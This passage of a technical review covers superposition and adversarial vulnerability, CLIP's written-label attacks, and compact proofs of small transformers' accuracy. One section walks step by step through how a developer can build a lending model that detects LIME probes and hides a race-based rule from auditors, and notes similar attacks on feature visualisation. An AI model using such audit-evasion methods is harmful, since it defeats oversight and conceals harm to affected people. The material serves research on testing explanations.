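aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ × (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is 0 when the two directions are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. Few features are active on ordinary inputs, so the sum is small, and the network can learn to ignore readings below some threshold.

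An attacker can make the sum large by changing many features slightly. Suppose that 40 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and that the network ignores readings below 0.1. Raising one of the 40 by 0.05 adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the target's reading, which has no effect. Raising all 40 by the same amount adds 0.2, and the network responds as if the target were present. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but here the overlaps determine which changes the attacker has to make.

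How much superposition helps the attacker depends on how the changes are limited. If the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.05, the target's reading can rise by 0.05 directly and by another 0.2 through the overlaps. The total of 0.25 is five times the direct change alone. Under an L2 limit on the features, the best combination of changes moves the reading only √(1 + 40 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.18 times as far as changing the target alone. This ratio grows as the layer represents more features per unit, and is √(100/20) ≈ 2.2 for 100 features spread evenly over 20 units.

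### Changing superposition in small networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account on networks of that size. Each network is trained to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Because the inputs are the features, superposition is easy to measure as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. Each feature the network represents adds about 1 to the sum, so the result is roughly the number of features per dimension.

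In their first experiment, Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition and measured robustness. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present in between 10% and 100% of the inputs. The networks packed more features into their 20 units when the features were rarer. To attack the networks, they then changed each input by a tenth of the average input length, in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for one dip when the networks arranged their features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, possibly because each feature then overlaps only one other and the attacker has few overlaps to combine.

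The inputs also differed between these networks, which could have affected the result. The second experiment avoids this by comparing networks trained on the same kind of data with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average overlap in the ordinary network was twice that in the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their total.

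### What sparse autoencoders add

In a real image classifier nobody knows the true features, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained on the values x of one layer. It computes a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Wx + b), and tries to rebuild x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by one of the numbers in z. Training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z),

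so the autoencoder has to rebuild each x from a few directions. (Some versions instead keep only the k largest numbers.) If the layer does store features in superposition, each direction should ideally match one of them.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. One was an ordinary version, and other researchers had trained the rest against attacks of different strengths. The more robust the classifier, the smaller the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since crowded features are harder to separate, and say they cannot think of another explanation. Another possible explanation is that the robust classifiers' activations vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct, even if the features in those directions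 overlapped just as much.

They also counted the active features on 100,000 images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 on unaltered images to 351 under PGD, as expected if attacks work by raising many features slightly. It rose only to 128 under FGSM, which also fools ordinary networks, so an attack does not seem to need the large increase. The autoencoders had learned from ordinary images and might respond to any unusual input with many weak activations, which could also explain the increase under PGD.

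Gorton and Lewis showed that making a real network, ResNet18, more robust changes a sign of superposition. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition directly in this network, so their work does not show that reducing it would improve robustness.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

If overlaps determine which changes work, we should be able to predict an attack from them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tried this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026; the 2025 version was titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*). In their small classifiers, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass everything through a layer with fewer units than classes. The researchers could recompute the right label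 after each attack, so they counted only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the right label.

For a linear network they proved that, under an L2 limit, the best way to raise class B over class A is to change the evidence for each class c in proportion to

w_c · (w_B − w_A),

where w_c is the direction of class c in the narrow layer. Their example has three classes and two units, with w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0, 1). If the third direction is (0.71, 0.71), the product is 0 and the attack leaves the third class's evidence alone. If it is (0.71, −0.71), the product is −1.41. The best attack then changes the evidence for the third class more than the evidence for A or B, which are −1 and +1. To anyone who knew only the rule for the right label, this change would look pointless.

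PGD found nearly the same changes as the formula. Their similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 units, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

The experiments that varied the number of classes per unit are more informative. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two units, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. The larger number of classes does not explain the drop, since a network with ten classes and five units reached 87.2%.

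Stevinson and colleagues also offer a reason why attacks transfer between networks. When the classes occurred independently in the training data, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes occurred together in the data, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, because in both cases similar data leads different networks to the same weakness.

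The evidence is mixed for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They used the overlaps in that layer to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other eight. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

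But the network with ten units was hardly more robust. At ε = 2/255, its accuracy under attack was 13.8%, compared with 11.5% for the network with two units, although its accuracy on unaltered images was 89.1%, compared with 57.6%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that reduced capacity does not cause the vulnerability. The figures also show that giving the last layer enough room does not remove it. Overlaps in that layer affect what an attack does to the other scores, but most of the weakness must come from somewhere else, perhaps crowding in earlier layers or non-robust features in the images. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

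### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. Their measure starts with a sparse autoencoder and calculates each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

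F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ),

and the amount of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer. Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of them has 70% of the activation and the others 10% each, F is only 2.56.

Bereska and colleagues trained networks of several sizes against PGD attacks of increasing strength. The number of effective features grew up to twofold on two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Very small networks lost features on every task, while the largest single-layer networks gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. The late-layer gains disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. They suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features,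 while one without it has to drop some.

They also list results that this does not explain. For example, in some cases moderate adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it below the starting point.

### Whether the results conflict

The two groups use the word superposition for different quantities:

| Measure | Used by | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
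| Features per dimension | Gorton and Lewis, small networks | How many features the weights represent |
| Autoencoder error at a fixed number of active features | Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18 | How well a few directions can rebuild the layer's values |
| Effective features per unit | Bereska and colleagues | How many features share the activation, and how evenly |

In small networks with known features, the first and third measures agree closely. Bereska and colleagues compared both with the visible pattern of overlaps and found a correlation of 0.99 when they calculated the measures from the network's weights. When they used a sparse autoencoder, which is necessary in a real network, their own measure still had a correlation of 0.94, while the weight-based one failed.

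In larger networks the measures can diverge because F ignores the angles between features. For example, if adversarial training changes the shares of four features from 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to 25% each, F rises from 2.56 to 4 even when the features' directions, and therefore their overlaps, stay the same. An attacker depends on the overlaps, so a higher F does not necessarily mean a larger weakness. Bereska and colleagues advise treating F as an indicator of how complex a layer's contents are rather than as a literal count.

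The networks differed as well. Gorton and Lewis used a network that had to represent 100 equally important features with 20 units, and a ResNet18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Both tasks are demanding for networks of those sizes, so Bereska and colleagues would also expect adversarial training to reduce superposition in them. The increases in superposition came mostly from easy tasks or wide networks.

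So the measurements do not contradict each other, but those of Bereska and colleagues count against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They do not show that superposition is harmless, because a network could gain features and still become more robust if adversarial training also removed the non-robust ones or separated the features whose overlap does the most damage. The 2026 paper by Stevinson and colleagues does not distinguish between these possibilities, since it leaves the effect of adversarial training on the arrangement of features to future work.

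Bereska and colleagues propose designing a network to limit superposition and then measuring its robustness, which would be a more decisive experiment. The tests on narrow-layer transformers come close to this for the output layer, where more room made little difference. Running the same test on the earlier layers, and measuring the overlaps directly, would show how much of a real classifier's weakness comes from superposition.

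## CLIP: how studying a model's neurons exposed an attack, and how explanations can be attacked

The superposition experiments used knowledge of a network's features to explain attacks that already worked. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI instead started by studying the units inside an image model called CLIP, and their findings led them to a new attack that requires only a pen and paper.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks, in batches of 32,768 pairs, so that the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions and those of mismatched ones do not. To use CLIP as a classifier, a developer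 writes a short description for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the description whose vector is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on labelled examples. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50.

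### Neurons that respond to written words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual neurons near the end of CLIP's image network. They looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most, made pictures of English words to see which words activated it, and used feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. They judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable.

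Many of these neurons respond to a subject however it appears. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron that fires for a photograph of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". Another fires for piggy banks and for a string of dollar signs. CLIP's training rewards this because captions often repeat words visible in the image, as *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* points out.

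If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, writing the name on a different object might change how the model classifies that object. Goh and colleagues tested this by sticking handwritten labels on household objects. For an unlabeled Granny Smith apple, CLIP gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 85.6% and "iPod" 0.4%. When the apple had a paper label reading "iPod", the probability of "Granny Smith" fell to 0.1% and that of "iPod" rose to 99.7%.

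Such extreme probabilities can come from small differences in similarity. CLIP takes the cosine similarity between its image and text vectors, multiplies it by a scale of up to 100 and applies a softmax. At a scale of 100, probabilities of 99.7% and 0.1% mean the similarities differ by only ln(997)/100, or about 0.07. So the 99.7% doesn't show that CLIP's image vector contained no information about the apple.

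To measure how often the attack works, Goh and colleagues put eight copies of the text at fixed positions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested a linear classifier trained on CLIP's internal values. It labelled 74.2% of the photographs correctly before the attack. The attack succeeded if the target became the most likely label, excluding photographs that already had that label.

| Target label | Added text | How the researchers found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
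|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | Studying neurons | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | Searching label names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | Studying neurons | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | Dollar signs | Studying neurons | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Studying the neurons was only part of how the attacks were found. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed these attacks after the team discovered that the model used text to classify images. A brute-force search through ImageNet's label names also found working attacks for "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library". Studying the neurons gave the researchers a reason to expect the attack to work, and led them to texts such as "trash" and "meow", which the search could not have found because they are not label names.

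### How far the explanation goes

In *Reading Isn't Believing*, Noever and Noever (2021) made CLIP label an apple "bee" with over 98% confidence by adding that word to the image. Adding "beetle", which was not among the available labels, also produced "bee". But the attack had limits. On a picture of a Model T car, a small "bike" only lowered CLIP's confidence, while a larger "mountain bike" changed the label. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such results occur.

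Whether CLIP makes a mistake here is debatable. The image does contain the word "iPod", and the classifier has to choose one label from a list that doesn't include "an apple with a paper label". More detailed descriptions can reduce the problem. Matching the word may be what the user of an image search engine wants, but a robot that has to fetch the apple must identify the object itself. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests written-label attacks on household robots for this reason. It cites SCAM, a collection of real photographs with misleading labels, on which 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% in accuracy.

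There is also evidence that researchers can isolate the information CLIP keeps about text in an image. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) found a way to separate CLIP's ability to recognise spelling from its ability to recognise objects. *Dyslexify* (2025) put a misleading word on each image and trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the values in each layer. At the last layer, the probes identified the word with more than 99% accuracy in every model tested. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The paper therefore also switches off the attention heads that carry the text information. This makes the models more resistant to misleading words, which is stronger evidence that they use the information.

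None of this explains ordinary adversarial examples. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort added a handwritten sticker with the correct label to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%. But small changes to the pixels, found by following the gradient, could still easily switch CLIP's prediction to a class that matched neither the image nor the sticker. When Fort allowed changes only to pixels on the sticker, the attack often failed, so the full-image attack did not work mainly by making the word unreadable.

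### Feature visualisation as an attack on a neuron

Feature visualisation, one of the tools that revealed these neurons, solves nearly the same problem as an adversarial attack. To visualise a unit, a researcher usually starts from random noise and changes the image x in gradient steps to

maximise over x: activation of the unit − λ × penalty(x).

An attacker starts from a photograph x and changes it in gradient steps to

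maximise over δ: score of the chosen wrong label for x + δ, with no pixel changing by more than ε.

The three-pixel network from the first section shows how similar feature visualisation and adversarial attacks are. Its first unit is h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − x₃), which has gradient (2, −1, −1) while the unit is on. Feature visualisation follows this gradient until the pixels reach their brightness limits at (1, 0, 0). This image, with a bright first pixel and two dark ones, activates the unit most. The attack on the label "stop sign" followed the gradient (−0.90, 0.45, 0.45), which is the unit's gradient multiplied by −0.45, but stopped after changing each pixel by 0.06.

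Both methods can also fail when the gradient is zero. For the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), the second unit is off and its gradient is zero, so a visualisation of that unit that starts there would never change the image.

On a large network, maximising a unit without a penalty tends to produce a noisy pattern that a person cannot recognise. Researchers get recognisable images by adding constraints:

- A total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 costs 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 costs only 1, so the penalty discourages fine noise.
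- Shifting, rotating or resizing the image at random before each step removes patterns that excite the unit only in one exact position.
- Searching through the internal values of an image generator, instead of through pixels, keeps the result close to the kind of picture the generator learned to make.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* adds another term, which steers the image towards a theme such as faces, logos or text. This helps when a neuron responds to several kinds of image, because an ordinary visualisation may show only one kind or mix them together. Because the researcher chooses the theme, a clear picture of a face shows that a face can excite the neuron, but not that faces are what usually excites it.

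### Faults found by pasting and planting

Researchers can test an interpretation by using it to predict a new failure. Shan Carter and colleagues did this in 2019 with Activation Atlas, a map of what a layer of a neural network responds to. They recorded the layer's values for a million images, grouped similar values, and made a feature visualisation for the average of each group. The part of the map associated with "great white shark" included something like a baseball, whose red stitching may resemble a shark's mouth. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled the photograph "great white shark".

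In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) started from an attack instead. They adjusted the internal values of an image generator until it produced a patch that covered one-sixteenth of an image and made a ResNet-50 output a chosen label. The patch had to work in many photographs and positions, so it could not depend on the details of one picture. Extra loss terms favoured patches that looked realistic and resembled a definite object other than the target.

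Patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that a traffic light would have the same effect, and pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network's label changed from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97% confidence.

Inserting another picture is not usually enough to produce this effect. When the researchers pasted in ordinary photographs of the target class, the average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. But the bee is one chosen example, and we can't tell from it how many other guesses failed.

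*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* makes this kind of test easier to repeat. It follows each neuron's effect through the later attention heads to CLIP's output and describes that effect in words. Many neurons respond to unrelated things, such as ships and cars. The researchers used these accidental links to generate many images that CLIP misclassified.

Even a large set of successful attacks does not show how many faults a tool misses, because measuring that requires knowing what the faults are. Stephen Casper and colleagues therefore published a benchmark in 2023 with faults they had planted themselves. They trained an image classifier to output a particular wrong label whenever an image contained one of 12 triggers, which were small patches, changes of visual style, or ordinary objects. People who had not seen the triggers then looked at the images an interpretability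 tool produced and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options.

With the best tool, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers also tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. These methods often failed to highlight the trigger even in images that contained it.

The 49% probably overstates the tools' usefulness in one respect, since someone looking for an unknown fault has no list of eight options. But the participants were not experts on the network and could not run follow-up tests, which may have lowered the score. The benchmark shows that the better tools can find faults, but a developer who uses one and finds nothing has little evidence that the network is free of them.

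### Attacks that change the explanation

So far, the network's output was the target. An attacker can also leave the output alone and change the explanation. Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed this for saliency maps in 2017. A simple saliency map gives each pixel the size of its gradient. Write I(x) for the map of an image x. The attack tries to

maximise over δ: the difference between I(x) and I(x + δ), with no pixel changing by more than ε and the label staying the same.

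In the three-pixel network, the map for (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) is (2, 1, 1), so the second and third pixels seem equally important. Changing the image to (0.51, 0.52, 0.35) switches on the unit h₂. The score is now 0.03 and the label is still "stop sign", but the map is (4, 3, 1), so the second pixel seems three times as important as the third. The pixel changes are large here because the network is tiny. In a network with many thousands of units, small changes to an image can switch many of them on or off.

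The map lists the gradients accurately in both cases, but it doesn't show what the network relies on for all similar images. Ghorbani and colleagues found pairs of images that looked the same to people and received the same label, but whose maps highlighted quite different parts.

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) offers a partial defence. It argues that an attacker who changes the label will find it hard to keep the explanation unchanged, if the explanations are compared using a suitable measure. Ghorbani's attack does the reverse, changing the explanation while keeping the label the same. The paper also reports that training networks to keep their explanations stable makes both their labels and their explanations more robust.

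In another threat model, the attacker is the developer, who wants a bad model to pass an audit. In 2019, Dylan Slack and colleagues used this threat model to attack two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The weights are the explanation of the model's decision. SHAP estimates each feature's contribution by replacing different combinations of the input's values with values from other records. Both methods therefore run the model on records that may look unlike any real one, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

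Suppose a lender wants to decide loans by race and hide this from an auditor who uses LIME:

1. The lender takes real applications and alters copies of them in the same way as LIME.
2. It trains a detector to tell the copies from the real applications.
3. It builds a model with two rules. If the detector classifies an application as real, race alone decides. Otherwise the decision depends on something harmless, such as whether the application number is even.
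4. The auditor asks LIME to explain the rejection of a real applicant. LIME makes 1,000 altered copies, and the detector recognises 950 of them.
5. The harmless rule decides those 950 cases, and race decides the other 50. If the two inputs vary independently and the detector's errors are random, LIME gives the application number a weight of about 0.95 and race a weight of about 0.05.

Race alone decided the applicant's case, but the explanation gave it almost no weight. Slack and colleagues built models like this using data on criminal defendants, crime in local communities and credit applicants. They could hide the biased rule from both LIME and SHAP, although this was harder with SHAP.

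Robert Geirhos and colleagues used the same idea against feature visualisation in 2023. Images made by feature visualisation look different from photographs, so a network can learn to tell them apart. The researchers built networks that processed photographs almost exactly as before, but visualising a unit produced an unrelated picture of their choice. They also found that visualisations and photographs activate quite different units through much of an unmanipulated network, so a visualisation may mislead people even without an attacker.

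Researchers have since tested sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's values from a few learned directions. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an attack similar to Ghorbani's, in which small changes to a text could alter which directions were active, usually with little effect on the language model's output. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights. The resulting directions scored about as well on automatic measures of interpretability as directions from trained models.

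*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. With real language models, autoencoders whose directions were fixed at random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. These results weaken some of the evidence on superposition, because Gorton and Lewis's counts of active features in ResNet18 are weak evidence unless the autoencoder's directions match the network's own.

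### When an explanation counts as evidence

Testers can take ideas from any interpretability tool, even if its explanations are unreliable, as long as they run the resulting inputs. Anyone can stick the label on the apple or paste in the traffic light and see what the network does, just as anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running it.

An explanation has to meet a much higher standard if a developer offers it as a reason to trust a system. Suppose the carmaker with the stop-sign recogniser submits saliency maps that highlight the letters and the red border, and says that the recogniser relies on these. A reviewer could first ask the carmaker for predictions. For example, covering the letters should lower the score more than covering an equally large part of the background, on most of a set of photographs chosen in advance. If the explanation concerns a unit inside the network,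 changing that unit's value should also have the predicted effect.

The method that produced the maps also needs testing. The reviewer can apply it to a copy of the recogniser with random weights, which should give less convincing maps. The reviewer can also apply it to copies with planted faults, such as always giving the label "speed limit" when a particular sticker is present. If the method misses half of the planted faults, a clean result on the real recogniser is weak evidence that it has no faults.

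In the last test, an adaptive attack, someone who knows the method tries to build a recogniser that relies on something else, such as the pole, but produces the same maps. If they succeed, the maps may still help an honest developer find mistakes, but a regulator cannot accept them as proof of how a supplier's system works. The regulator would need access to the weights, and tests on inputs that the system cannot distinguish from those it receives in use.

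Even if an explanation passes all these tests, the results support it only for the inputs and changes that the reviewers tried. They can make it less likely that the model also depends on some hidden feature, but ruling that out for a whole set of inputs would require a proof that includes the explanation.

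## Small transformers: using an understanding of the network to shorten a proof

An explanation of a network can look convincing and still be wrong, as the attacks on LIME and saliency maps showed. One way to test an explanation is to base a proof on it. Someone who knows how a network computes its answers should be able to prove that most of them are right without running the network on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers.

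General-purpose verifiers usually prove something about a small region of inputs. Gross and colleagues instead prove a lower limit on accuracy over all possible inputs.

### How the transformer finds the largest number

The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as (3, 17, 40, 25). The transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU units, and it outputs a score for each of the 64 possible answers. The proof deals with three parts of it:

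- The first part sets the attention, which is the weight that each number in the sequence receives. The weights add up to 1.
- The second part changes the 64 scores according to which numbers received the attention.
- The direct path adds a contribution from the last number in the sequence, whatever the attention.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these transformers, which averaged 99.92% accuracy and all worked in much the same way. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so most of the attention usually goes to the largest number. The second part raises the score of the number that received the attention. The direct path and the order of the numbers have little effect.

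### From 17 million sequences to 179,000 cases

The brute-force proof runs the transformer on every sequence. With four numbers there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, which a computer can handle. With 20 numbers there are 64²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. Gross and colleagues estimate that running them all would take about 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

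A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Pick one wrong answer. For each number in the sequence, let w be its attention before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and let v be how much attending to it favours the wrong answer over the right one. The direct path adds a fixed amount s. The wrong answer loses if

(sum of w × v) / (sum of w) + s < 0.

Multiplying by the sum of w, which is positive, gives

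sum of w × (v + s) < 0.

Each number now contributes a separate term. If we ignore their order, the total for (3, 17, 40, 25) is halfway between the totals for (3, 3, 40, 25) and (17, 17, 40, 25). If both of those are negative, the original total is too. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

To count these cases, call the largest number m:

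1. If the last number is m, the other number can be absent, or it can be any of the m smaller numbers in one, two or three copies. That gives 1 + 3m cases.
2. If the last number is one of the m smaller ones, m must appear earlier, which leaves room for at most two copies of the other number. That gives m × (1 + 2m) cases.
3. Adding both for every m from 0 to 63 gives 178,816 cases, about one for every 94 sequences.

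For sequences of 20 numbers, the same count gives 1,576,576 cases instead of 1.3 × 10³⁶.

The proof assumes the least favourable order in each case, so it guarantees less than the true accuracy. The average guaranteed accuracy was 95.3% for sequences of four numbers and 88.4% for sequences of 20, and the proofs for 20 numbers took less than two minutes. An attacker could choose inputs from the 4.7% of four-number sequences that the proof does not cover. But the proof shows which groups of sequences it covers, so a user could accept only those.

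### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

The number of cases still grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here 64), because the proof covers every combination of largest number, last number and other number. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by using the fact that numbers well below the largest receive almost no attention. They replaced all of these numbers with a single worst case, and counted a sequence as a failure if another number was too close to the largest.

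They also simplified the attention scores, which form a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each combination of last number and number receiving attention. Nearly all the variation follows one pattern, in which larger numbers receive higher scores whatever the last number is. That pattern can be described with only 128 values, but the proof then needs a limit on the remaining error.

| Proof strategy | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations | Unexplained dimensions |
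|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also reduce attention to its main pattern | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |
| Also use a cheaper limit on the attention error | 31.6% | 2 million | 4,000 |

The last two strategies save little or nothing on a network this small, but with them the work on the attention scores grows more slowly as the vocabulary or the network gets larger.

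These proofs also lose accuracy when they take the worst case of each part of the network separately, as interval bounds do. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into another before taking worst cases. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%.

### What the proofs show about understanding

The unexplained dimensions in the table are the values that the proof has to compute one by one because the explanation does not predict them. The brute-force proof has 64⁵ of them, or about 1.1 billion, because it computes 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer values unexplained. Gross and colleagues conclude that shortening a proof requires more understanding of the network.

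The second finding is that a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. Some of the 151 transformers had attention tables that followed the main pattern more closely than others, and proofs that relied on this pattern gave higher guarantees for them. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how closely the tables followed the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

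The second finding appears only when one compares different transformers under the same strategy. The table may seem to show the opposite, since the guarantees fall as the explanations cover more of the network, but each step down the table also discards more detail, which reduces accuracy even if the explanation is good.

### Small errors that add up

The attention table is the product of four matrices. When Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from these matrices, the remainder looked like random noise. In the transformer they examined most closely, this noise changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is nearly harmless.

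But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying the matrices out, which a shorter proof has to avoid. One alternative is to find the most that each matrix can stretch any vector and multiply these limits together. This gives an error of up to 43, equivalent to a difference of about six between two numbers. A measure of each matrix's size that takes even less computation gives a limit of 2,732, equivalent to a difference of about 390, which is useless because the numbers only go up to 63.

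Two small matrices show why the limits grow. One doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, and the other does the reverse. Each can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 2, so multiplying the limits gives 4, but applying both matrices leaves every vector unchanged. Anyone who does not know how the errors combine has to assume the worst case at every step.

Gross and colleagues found a better method that lowered the limit to 5.67, but had no equally good method for the shortest proofs. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't accumulate.

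### Modular addition and permutations

The first transformers had no ReLU units, which are harder to summarise. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers with 512 ReLU units. The task was addition modulo 59, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, so 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described what the ReLU layer computes but had confirmed it only by running the network on every input.

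Yip and colleagues found that the units together approximate an integral. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, with φ running from −π to π, it is

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here k is a multiple of 2π/59, and the right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve. The error of a rectangle depends on its width and on how steep the curve can be, so a proof can bound the total error in one pass over the units, without running the network on any inputs.

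In the main network, these limits were between 48% and 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. The limits are loose partly because they add the errors of all the rectangles, even though errors in opposite directions partly cancel. They also cover only the nonlinear part of this layer's calculation, so they do not guarantee the accuracy of the whole transformer.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to choose between rival explanations of how a network works. Their networks combined two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that combined parts of both.

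Their verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network, then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. A wrong explanation can therefore produce a weak guarantee but never a false one. With the new explanation, the verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than brute force. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations.

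### Attempts on language models

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to describe several layers. The main tests used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The proof follows the error through the model:

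error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer.

The resulting limits for the whole model are too loose to guarantee anything, but those within a single layer of ReLU-like units are informative. Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%.

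*BlockCert* (2025) applies a theorem checked by the proof assistant Lean to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. But it uses error limits measured on a set of prompts, so the result isn't guaranteed to hold for other inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has the narrower goal of checking claims about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods that use an interpretation of a model to prove its accuracy, or that find circuits with provable guarantees, still work only on small models.

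### Does proof length measure understanding?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test of whether an explanation is both accurate and simple. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* goes further and proposes proof length as a measure of how well someone understands a network.

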